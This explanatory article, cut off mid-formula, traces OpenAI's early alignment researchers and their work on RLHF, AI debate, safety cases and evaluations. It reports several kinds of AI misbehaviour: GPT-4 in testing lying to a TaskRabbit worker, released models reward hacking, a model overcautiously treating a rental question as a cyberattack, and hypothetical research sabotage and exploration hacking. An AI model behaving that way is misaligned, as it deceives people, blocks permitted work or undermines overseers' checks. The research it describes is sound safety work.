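# Alumni of OpenAI's original alignment team and the organizations they shaped

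## The team at OpenAI, its methods and the five who left

From 2017 to 2023, a small group of researchers at OpenAI worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. The group's most widely used result is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and training pushes the first model toward outputs that the second scores highly. The group also worked on scalable oversight, methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check unaided. Its main idea for scalable oversight was debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge picks the winner.

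Dario Amodei, one of the group's early authors, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Geoffrey Irving, Beth Barnes, Daniel Ziegler, Jacob Hilton and Ryan Lowe also left and went to a rival laboratory, a government institute and several nonprofits.

### The group and its leaders

By 2019 the group was called the Reflection team. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, he said he had hired Barnes, who came from a job assisting the chief scientist of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The engineer Chelsea Voss (2023) also says he hired her to work on alignment in 2019.

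Irving then moved to DeepMind and Christiano took over. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) names Christiano as the Reflection team's lead, and on his website he describes the job as running the language model alignment team. By March 2022, according to a footnote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), it was called the Alignment team and was led by Lowe and Jan Leike, another hire from DeepMind. That paper lists Christiano's affiliation as ARC and another co-author's as Anthropic. In July 2023 OpenAI launched a Superalignment team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Both quit in the same week of May 2024, Gizmodo reported.

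The other four had different backgrounds and roles. Ziegler, an engineer, spent three years at OpenAI building RLHF and the language model GPT-3, according to *Daniel Ziegler*, a biography from METR, a later employer. Lowe had studied dialogue systems at McGill University. The Org's *Ryan Lowe* dates his start at OpenAI to November 2019. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory. At OpenAI he worked on RLHF, scaling laws (how performance changes with a model's size and training) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. Besides running the debate tests described below, Barnes helped OpenAI set safety targets and checked its code-writing models for misalignment before release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*.

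The five were a loose group. None of the papers and posts described below has more than two of them among its main authors.

### Training on human comparisons

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents using human choices between pairs of behaviors. It took a person about five hours to make 5,000 judgments, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

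Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Ziegler was first author and Irving last. The researchers started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, and went through three steps.

1. The model wrote four continuations of the same passage, and a person picked the best one.
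2. The researchers trained a reward model on those picks. This was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gave each text a single number, r. Training adjusted the numbers so that the text the person had picked tended to come out highest.
3. The language model wrote new text, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the language model toward text with higher scores.

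Left to itself, the third step goes wrong. A reward model has only learned about text of the kind people compared, and a language model that chases its scores will wander off into strange text where the scores mean nothing. So the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is the reply. ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would write y, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes it, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the original. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, that reply loses 2.3β from its score (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10). Averaged over everything the model writes, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from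 another.

For simple matters of style, this worked well with very little data. After training on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's cheerful or vividly descriptive continuations to the original model's 86% of the time, and using 20,000 comparisons hardly improved the results. Summarizing was harder. Training on 60,000 comparisons produced what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but liked them no better than the article's first three sentences.

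The researchers were partly responsible for the copying. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is easy to verify. On his website, under *Selected papers*, Irving acknowledges that the models matched the labelers' preferences and that those preferences sometimes differed from the team's. The agreement rates support this. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labelers 46% of the time. Guessing would give 25% agreement.

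Stiennon and colleagues, including Ziegler and Lowe, tried to fix this in 2020. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labelers with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgments. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time on pairs of summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The reward model was also simpler. It gave each summary a score, and the difference between two scores was its estimate of the log odds that a person would prefer the first summary. If the first scored 1.1 higher, the estimated odds were about three to one in its favor.

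The published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on such comparisons beat the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Length explains some of the advantage, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. With length held constant, the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons still won about 65% of the time. The skill of these models also carried over to news articles, although they had no such training on news.

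InstructGPT, the 2022 model family from Ouyang and colleagues, extended the method from one task to nearly anything a customer might type. Lowe co-led the project's team and Hilton was a co-author. Forty contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for about 33,000. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the example answers, fitted a reward model to the rankings, and then ran PPO against the reward model. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

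Results on other measures were mixed. When a task required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test Hilton had helped write that measures whether models repeat popular falsehoods. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but its scores on two tests of social bias did not significantly improve. RLHF also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, but the researchers recovered most of that loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training.

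Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to grade a model with the same pool of people who supplied its training signal, because a high grade may only mean that the model has learned those people's quirks. Ouyang and colleagues brought in labelers who had produced none of the training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the win rates don't just reflect the quirks of individual labelers, but it reveals little about errors that most labelers would make. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values at large.

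### The debate game

All of this assumes that a person can recognize the better output on seeing it. Irving had been working on what to do when they can't since before the language experiments. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game:

1. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
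3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true things.
4. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, so each agent is trained purely to win.

Their example is a choice of vacation. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer, and the judge leans toward him. Alice points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known none of this, and needs to follow only one line of argument out of the enormous number that bear on the question. If both agents play as well as possible, they should end up on the line that matters. Similarly, a beginner can tell who won a game of Go between two masters by counting the score at the end.

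The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the winning strategy, and training agents to win will also train them to be honest.

A mathematical result supports this hope. In it, a computer program takes the place of the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If someone gives it answers to check, it can solve those in NP. If it judges a debate between two perfect players, it can solve those in PSPACE, which covers every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes.

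For example, suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a billion and how many of them are in each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge can catch a false claim about a billion numbers by checking whether that one is prime.

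The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, an assumption that caused trouble later. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that require much less computing power from the honest debater. The experimental evidence in 2018 was limited. Two agents argued over which digit an image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges in its conclusion that the method was still only a proposal for arguments in ordinary language.

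### Testing debate on people

No language model in 2019 could carry on such an argument, so the group used people instead. *Writeup*, a February 2020 post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the tests they ran with Long Ouyang and Irving in the second half of 2019. They reasoned that a physicist paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson will give lazy and wrong answers, and that a reward model fitted to the layperson's judgments would teach an AI system to do the same. If some set of rules could get honest answers from human experts, it might also get them from machines.

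Two people who understood the physics took part in each debate. One argued honestly for the right answer, while the other argued for a clearly worse answer and could mislead freely. A judge who knew little physics had to choose between the answers. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water with or without the bubble.) The target was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

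The early debates worked poorly. At first the debaters exchanged free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged the debates, often in a hurry. The researchers then brought in sharper judges who could question the debaters directly. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so careless judging could not have been the only problem.

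One cause was that dishonest debaters evaded awkward questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them or asking new ones, which steered the judge away from the weak point. The researchers responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Each debater made a short argument consisting of a few separate claims, and the other side could object to any of them. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

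Even narrow claims could be ambiguous, though. In a related puzzle about an iceberg in a tub, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from the iceberg, it sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub need not overflow, because the total displacement of the ice and air does not change. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could switch to the meaning that made that step true.

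The group devised cross-examination to address this problem. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know how the argument has developed since. The post again uses primes as an example. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20 (there are eight), then five up to 10 (there are four), then two "between 5 and 10". The last claim is true only if the range includes 5, which has already been counted in the lower range. If the opponent asks in advance what "between" means, the debater has to choose a definition and keep to it. People can't be copied as easily as AI systems, so the human debaters had to approximate the rule, for instance by replaying the debate from the point where an answer had shifted. In theory, cross-examination also raises the power of debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP.

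*Debate update*, which Barnes and Christiano published in December 2020, described further repairs. Some dishonest arguments used only true claims that together gave a false impression, so each round gained a question about whether the claims supported the conclusion. Some debaters could drag the same question out forever, so they now lost a few points for choosing where to go next. Probabilities also needed new scoring, because if something has a 98% chance of being true and a debater calls it 99.99%, simple win-or-lose judging rewards the exaggeration 98% of the time.

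None of the changes fixed the problem that Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate, so a false claim can survive the debate. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of smaller ones, though nobody knows which. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors because it has none below some number X and none above X. One of those claims must be false. The honest debater knows this, but could only say which one by finding the factors. The dishonest debater can make the same objection to the honest side's proof, saying that it contains a mistake but that they don't know where.

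Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a sensible judge might see through this particular case, since factoring is famously hard. The physics cases worried them more. They could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. In their method, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way, and keeps going. The debater ends up either defending something true or relying on many false assumptions that nobody has identified. The judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step that anyone checks is fine, just as in an honest argument about a hard question.

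Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play in a debate might take more computing power than any debater has. The tests showed that ordinary people could create the situation more or less at will. If debaters cannot reliably find the flaw in a big argument, a judge can trust only arguments small enough to search for errors, or robust enough to survive a few of them. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

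The studies were modest, and Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in an April 2021 interview that even "experiments" was a slightly strong word for them. Their small scale matters less because the result was negative. A few dozen debates could never have shown that honesty always wins, but they could disprove it by turning up one dishonest strategy that keeps working. In 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution.

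### Where the five went

Biographies of the five tend to list their jobs in order without years, so the dates below are mostly limits inferred from dated papers and interviews. Irving was still part of the debate project at the end of 2019, and Christiano led the team by September 2020. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists DeepMind as Irving's next employer. Barnes was still at OpenAI when she spoke to Filan in April 2021. Ziegler co-wrote the summarization paper of September 2020, and by August 2022 he was a team lead at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, according to Filan's introduction to *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Hilton and Lowe were both at OpenAI for InstructGPT in March 2022. Hilton's other papers in the table come from dblp's *Jacob Hilton*.

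| | Role at OpenAI | Main papers and posts there | Left OpenAI | First destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Led the Reflection team | *AI safety via debate* (2018); *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) | Late 2019 or 2020 | DeepMind |
| Beth Barnes | Ran the human debate tests; checked code models for misalignment | *Writeup* (2020); *Debate update* (2020) | After April 2021 | Alignment Research Center, where she started the evaluations project that became METR |
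| Daniel Ziegler | Engineer on RLHF and GPT-3 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019); *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) | Between September 2020 and August 2022 | Redwood Research |
| Jacob Hilton | Researcher on RLHF, scaling laws and interpretability | *TruthfulQA* (2022); InstructGPT (2022); *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) | After March 2022 | Alignment Research Center |
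| Ryan Lowe | Co-led the Alignment team with Leike | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020); InstructGPT (2022) | After March 2022 | Meaning Alignment Institute |

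## Geoffrey Irving: DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Resolution

At DeepMind, Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team and continued both lines of his OpenAI work. He helped extend RLHF to a chatbot called Sparrow, and he worked on the theory of debate. He later joined the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and then moved to Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2026.

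### Sparrow

InstructGPT's labelers ranked whole answers, so each ranking had to cover helpfulness, accuracy and harm together. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) separated these criteria. Irving was one of three supervisors of the project behind that paper.

The researchers wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. In one task, paid raters picked the best of several possible replies. In another, they saw a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and reported whether they had succeeded. The researchers used the picks to train a standard reward model and the attacks to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule in a conversation. Reinforcement learning then pushed Sparrow toward replies that scored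 well on both, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, as at OpenAI.

Specific rules made raters' judgments more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters' agreement was 0.53 when they judged whether a conversation broke any of the specific rules about harm, and 0.37 when they judged whether the same conversations were harmful in general.

Sparrow could also search Google and show a passage from the results beside its answer, so raters didn't have to rely on their own knowledge. It drafted eight replies, four with search results and four without, and gave the one with the best combined score. When it cited evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. A supported answer can still be false, so the researchers also fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves. They rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or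 mostly true, but added that it would not be hard for someone to get false answers from it if they tried.

When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. It did no better than simpler versions of the model on the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on those rules to protect the raters' well-being, and web searches returned convincing pages that misled the model. The training also made some social biases worse. A model can follow a rule against sexist remarks and still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists.

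Irving told 80,000 Hours that the team trained Sparrow on some poems because they wanted it to write poetry as well. Afterward, it still avoided racism when answering factual questions, but it readily wrote racist verse. He gave no figures, and this is one story about a 2022 model, but he offers it as a reason to doubt that good behavior in one area carries over to another.

### Doubly-efficient debate

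Irving's other project at DeepMind was doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which call for human judgment. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee three things:

- The honest debater needs roughly T log T steps, which is not much more than doing the task.
- People make a fixed number of judgments, however long the task is.
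- The honest debater is favored to win even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

When human judgments are noisy, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more certain. This version also requires that tiny shifts in those judgments have little effect on the final answer.

Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One debater writes out the whole review. It leaves out one study, estimating a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in that study. The other debater may challenge any step, and challenges this one. Human raters then look at that study alone. The first debater wins if close to 75% of them see a clear flaw, and the second wins otherwise.

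The first debater has to write out the full argument, so the guarantee covers only tasks where a person with enough patience could have checked it. The 2018 game was meant to let debaters focus on one disputed point of an argument far too long to write down, and obfuscated arguments cause problems there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments under future work in their conference slides. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that use a single AI system, with no opponent, for the same kind of task.

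### Joining the government

In December 2023 Irving accepted a job at the British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He started in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist.

Irving said he moved mainly because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to know about the risks and help developers coordinate. His other main reason was that very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought UK AISI was the better choice. He had also been uneasy at the laboratories because safety work there speeds up AI development as well.

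Soon after he arrived, UK AISI set up a team to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The team later split into several because different risks required different work. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explains that where companies already had defenses, as they did against people misusing models for biological weapons, staff could try to break them. No company had defenses against AI systems that might escape human control when the work began, so staff had to simulate some and then attack those. The work on alignment was even harder to define.

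### Prover-estimator debate

At UK AISI, Irving returned to the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the debate game so that the second debater only has to give reasonable odds instead of finding the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that she is right, and she earns a small reward if his estimate favors her.
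2. Alice bets that Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks her claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they fit together. He might say, for instance, that exactly one is false.
4. These probabilities imply a new estimate for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice bet on, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
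5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048, the product of two unknown primes, is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can't find the factor, but a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. So he says that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, and gives each a 90% chance of being true. To profit, Alice has to show that he is wrong about a particular range. If she bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

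The main theorem guarantees that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob can limit her average winnings using not much more computing power than she has. The extra computing power grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few. The theorem also guarantees an honest Alice a positive average reward whatever Bob does, provided she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable.

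An argument is stable if small errors in its parts cause only small errors in the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that most do. Here ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. A proof with 100 steps that all have to hold has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to invalidate it.

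If an argument is unstable, Bob could lie about the main claim and spread the lie over many subclaims, each only slightly wrong, so that an honest Alice would gain almost nothing by catching him. Alice may then lose even when she is right and both debaters know it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes the method less useful but no less safe, because false answers still lose. For mathematical claims, they suggest asking for proofs that a computer can check.

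Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether another protocol could work without them. The theorem concerns average rewards over many questions, so a judge can still get a particular question wrong. It shows that a good Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing him needs the right answers in advance, so ordinary training would have to find him another way. The method also doesn't correct for people's systematic mistakes, and the paper reports no experiments with language models. An early version had an error in the main theorem, which coauthors Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. According to the acknowledgments, Barnes questioned the stability requirement and Jacob Hilton gave detailed comments. Irving's 2026 remark that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution came after this work.

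### A safety case based on debate

Even a perfect protocol would be only one part of an argument that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the other parts the argument would need. Irving was a co-author, as was Benjamin Hilton of UK AISI (not to be confused with Jacob Hilton).

They imagine an AI company using a somewhat superhuman system to do AI research. The danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by faking results. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. To call this safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

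1. Debate training has reached an equilibrium, a point where neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. At that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their sketch. The first claim fails if a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. They have several ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method, and they call their belief that it is the main obstacle to the first claim "mostly a hunch". The second claim depends on stability, for which they leave the evidence blank, and on human judges without serious systematic biases. It also assumes that step-by-step arguments lead to the truth, which may not hold in research, where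 good judgment is often hard to put into words. The fourth claim would not hold where one bad action could be catastrophic. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind. The sketch is more useful as a list of what is missing, which includes much that a theorem about debate can't settle by itself.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's alignment team also ran a fund, the Alignment Project, to get outsiders working on such gaps. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The fund offered grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing from Amazon. Anthropic was among the backers, and the advisory board included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.

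The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The team shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Many of the recipients came from outside AI. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for example, are studying how rules and incentives could constrain AI systems, and a Stanford group is trying to make the results of training more predictable. The projects cover a much wider range of approaches than the OpenAI team did, though the announcement came too early to include results.

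When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed most of the work he cared about needed an AI company's models and computers. Running research outside a company changed his mind, and in *Reflections on AISI* he calls his earlier view "a bad take". He writes that some work does need that access, but that people inside the companies come to think only that work matters, and their safety efforts end up within a narrow range. He still thinks more of the companies' safety researchers should join governments, since the companies already have many and governments have few.

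### Resolution

In June 2026 Irving and colleagues launched a nonprofit called Sequent. They renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a friend's startup was already called Sequent. It brought together researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to join Timaeus. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

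Resolution wants reasons to trust a superhuman system before anyone trains one. Its founders don't think any one approach is likely to provide them, so they are betting on several:

- **Scalable oversight**, including debate.
- **Learning theory**, which studies what neural networks learn and when.
- **Heuristic arguments**, the Alignment Research Center's approach to explaining what a model does.
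- **Game theory**, including the study of how ideal agents would reason.
- **Personas**, the clusters of traits that models pick up from human writing. A model trained to write insecure code, for instance, may also start praising dictators.

They hope that one area can fill gaps in another. For example, debate is useless if training never reaches the honest equilibrium, and learning theory might show whether it will. The first claim of the 2025 safety case is that training does reach it.

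Resolution also plans to have AI systems do much of the research. Irving argues that theory suits them better than experiments, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can check it. The launch announcement cites rapid progress in coding agents since late 2025 and an AI disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. It also acknowledges that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that errors of judgment are hard to catch. A correct proof about a badly chosen model of AI training could give false confidence.

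Resolution's founders first hoped to raise $100–150 million. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving granted them $160 million, confirming the grant six weeks after the first conversation. According to Resolution, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Some of the money will go to researchers elsewhere.

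### The dispute over generalization

Resolution is betting against an idea Irving already disputed at OpenAI. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei sketched their disagreement on a blackboard in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if you trained a model on plenty of good behavior and scaled it up, that behavior would carry over. Irving expected something to change as models passed human level, and all the training data would come from before that point.

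There is a good case for Amodei's view. Machine learning has advanced for decades through trial and error, and the companies can test fixes on the most capable models, while theorists have to work with simplified ones. Irving himself cites OpenAI research in which training a model to behave well in some ways improved its behavior in others. His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that a more capable model than Sparrow would surely understand that a ban on racism covers poems. Irving agrees that generalization may improve with capability, and that the companies' mix of character training, AI-assisted supervision and close monitoring could work.

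But Irving doesn't think they should count on it. Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, treated his question about a rental contract as a possible cyberattack. Companies have tried hard to stop models from reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), but released models still do it. Irving compares the problem to Go. A program trained only against a weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent but fail against anyone better. A model supervised by people less capable than itself could similarly learn to exploit their mistakes.

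His examples from chatbots are weak evidence for a sudden change. The racist poems and the rental contract were failures that somebody noticed and could fix, which is how the companies' approach is supposed to work. The Go example is stronger, but it suggests that bad supervision would also make models less capable. Irving accepts that this might slow progress, but argues that a company that accidentally trains a weak model will notice and try again, whereas it may not get another chance if it trains a model that seizes power.

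The dispute depends on how much warning there will be. If models change gradually as they pass human level, the companies should see problems while those are still small, and they will probably learn more from direct experience than from theory. If the change is abrupt, experience with today's models could mislead them.

Theory may come too late in either case. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, though he allows that it could take ten. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in December 2020, and a partial answer, prover-estimator debate, took another four and a half years. It took tests with people to show how serious the problem was, even though the theory needed to describe it is simple. At that pace, Resolution would need automation to speed up its work enormously, and Resolution is not confident that this will happen in time.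 It also expects to prove guarantees only for simplified versions of how neural networks learn, not for real networks.

Irving replies that very few people have tried, so easy discoveries may remain, and that finding a serious obstacle would also be valuable because it would strengthen the case for slowing down. He thinks AI companies should slow down now, and that fewer than ten people might need to agree for that to happen.

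## Beth Barnes and Daniel Ziegler: METR and Redwood Research

While Irving turned to theory, Daniel Ziegler and Beth Barnes kept running experiments, usually paying people to do part of the work. At Redwood Research, Ziegler tried to make a model's worst failures rarer. Barnes founded what is now METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and reviews companies' claims about their safety. Ziegler later worked at METR too.

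### Adversarial training at Redwood

RLHF improves a model's typical output, which is not enough if a single failure could be catastrophic. Ziegler's project at Redwood, which Christiano had proposed, tested adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. Their system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no character was injured.

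A language model trained on fan fiction proposed the new sentence. A smaller model, the classifier, scored how likely the sentence was to involve an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another. A failure meant that the classifier had let through a sentence involving an injury.

The researchers trained the first classifier on about 166,000 story snippets that contractors had labeled. They then attacked it in three ways, adding the new examples to the training data each time:

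1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand that described an injury but still got a low score.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words affecting the score most and suggested replacements that would lower it.

After this training, the average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes by hand, and from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool. The failures also became milder. In one snippet that fooled the first classifier, a character insists that nothing is wrong with their hand, and someone replies that it's the only one they have. In a small sample of snippets that fooled the final classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had died.

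Still, a contractor with the tool could usually break the final version in about half an hour. Contractors mostly found borderline cases, but the researchers found plainly described injuries by using the same tool with other strategies. The training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. In a test on 100,000 snippets, the first and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Most of that reliability came from a very strict threshold. The final classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, yet people liked the sentences that got through about as much as unfiltered ones.

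Redwood later admitted that its first write-up had been too positive. The goal was a system that never failed catastrophically, but the project mainly showed that the training slowed attackers down. Comparing the classifiers by random sampling would also take a huge number of labels, because the best and worst differed by a single missed injury in 100,000 snippets.

After two years at Redwood, Ziegler led research on AI agents at METR, which now lists him as a former employee. He later joined Anthropic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) lists Anthropic as his affiliation and notes that he did his part of the work at METR.

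### From ARC Evals to METR

In 2022 Barnes started ARC Evals, a project at the Alignment Research Center, whose other work was theoretical. She started it to do the kind of testing she had done at OpenAI, but from outside the AI companies.

ARC Evals tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the testers let the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether, with a little money and a cloud server, it could earn more, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down. It could not do so effectively. In one exercise, though, it got a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The result was only partly reassuring, because ARC Evals did not have the final version and could not fine-tune the model, which might have improved its performance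 on such tasks.

In December 2023 the project became an independent nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Barnes is its chief executive. METR says it has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that it is a partner of UK AISI.

### How time horizons work

METR's best-known way of tracking how fast models are improving is the time horizon, since passing or failing a set of dangerous tasks tells you little about that. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes.

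METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and staff check for runs in which it passed by cheating.

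METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

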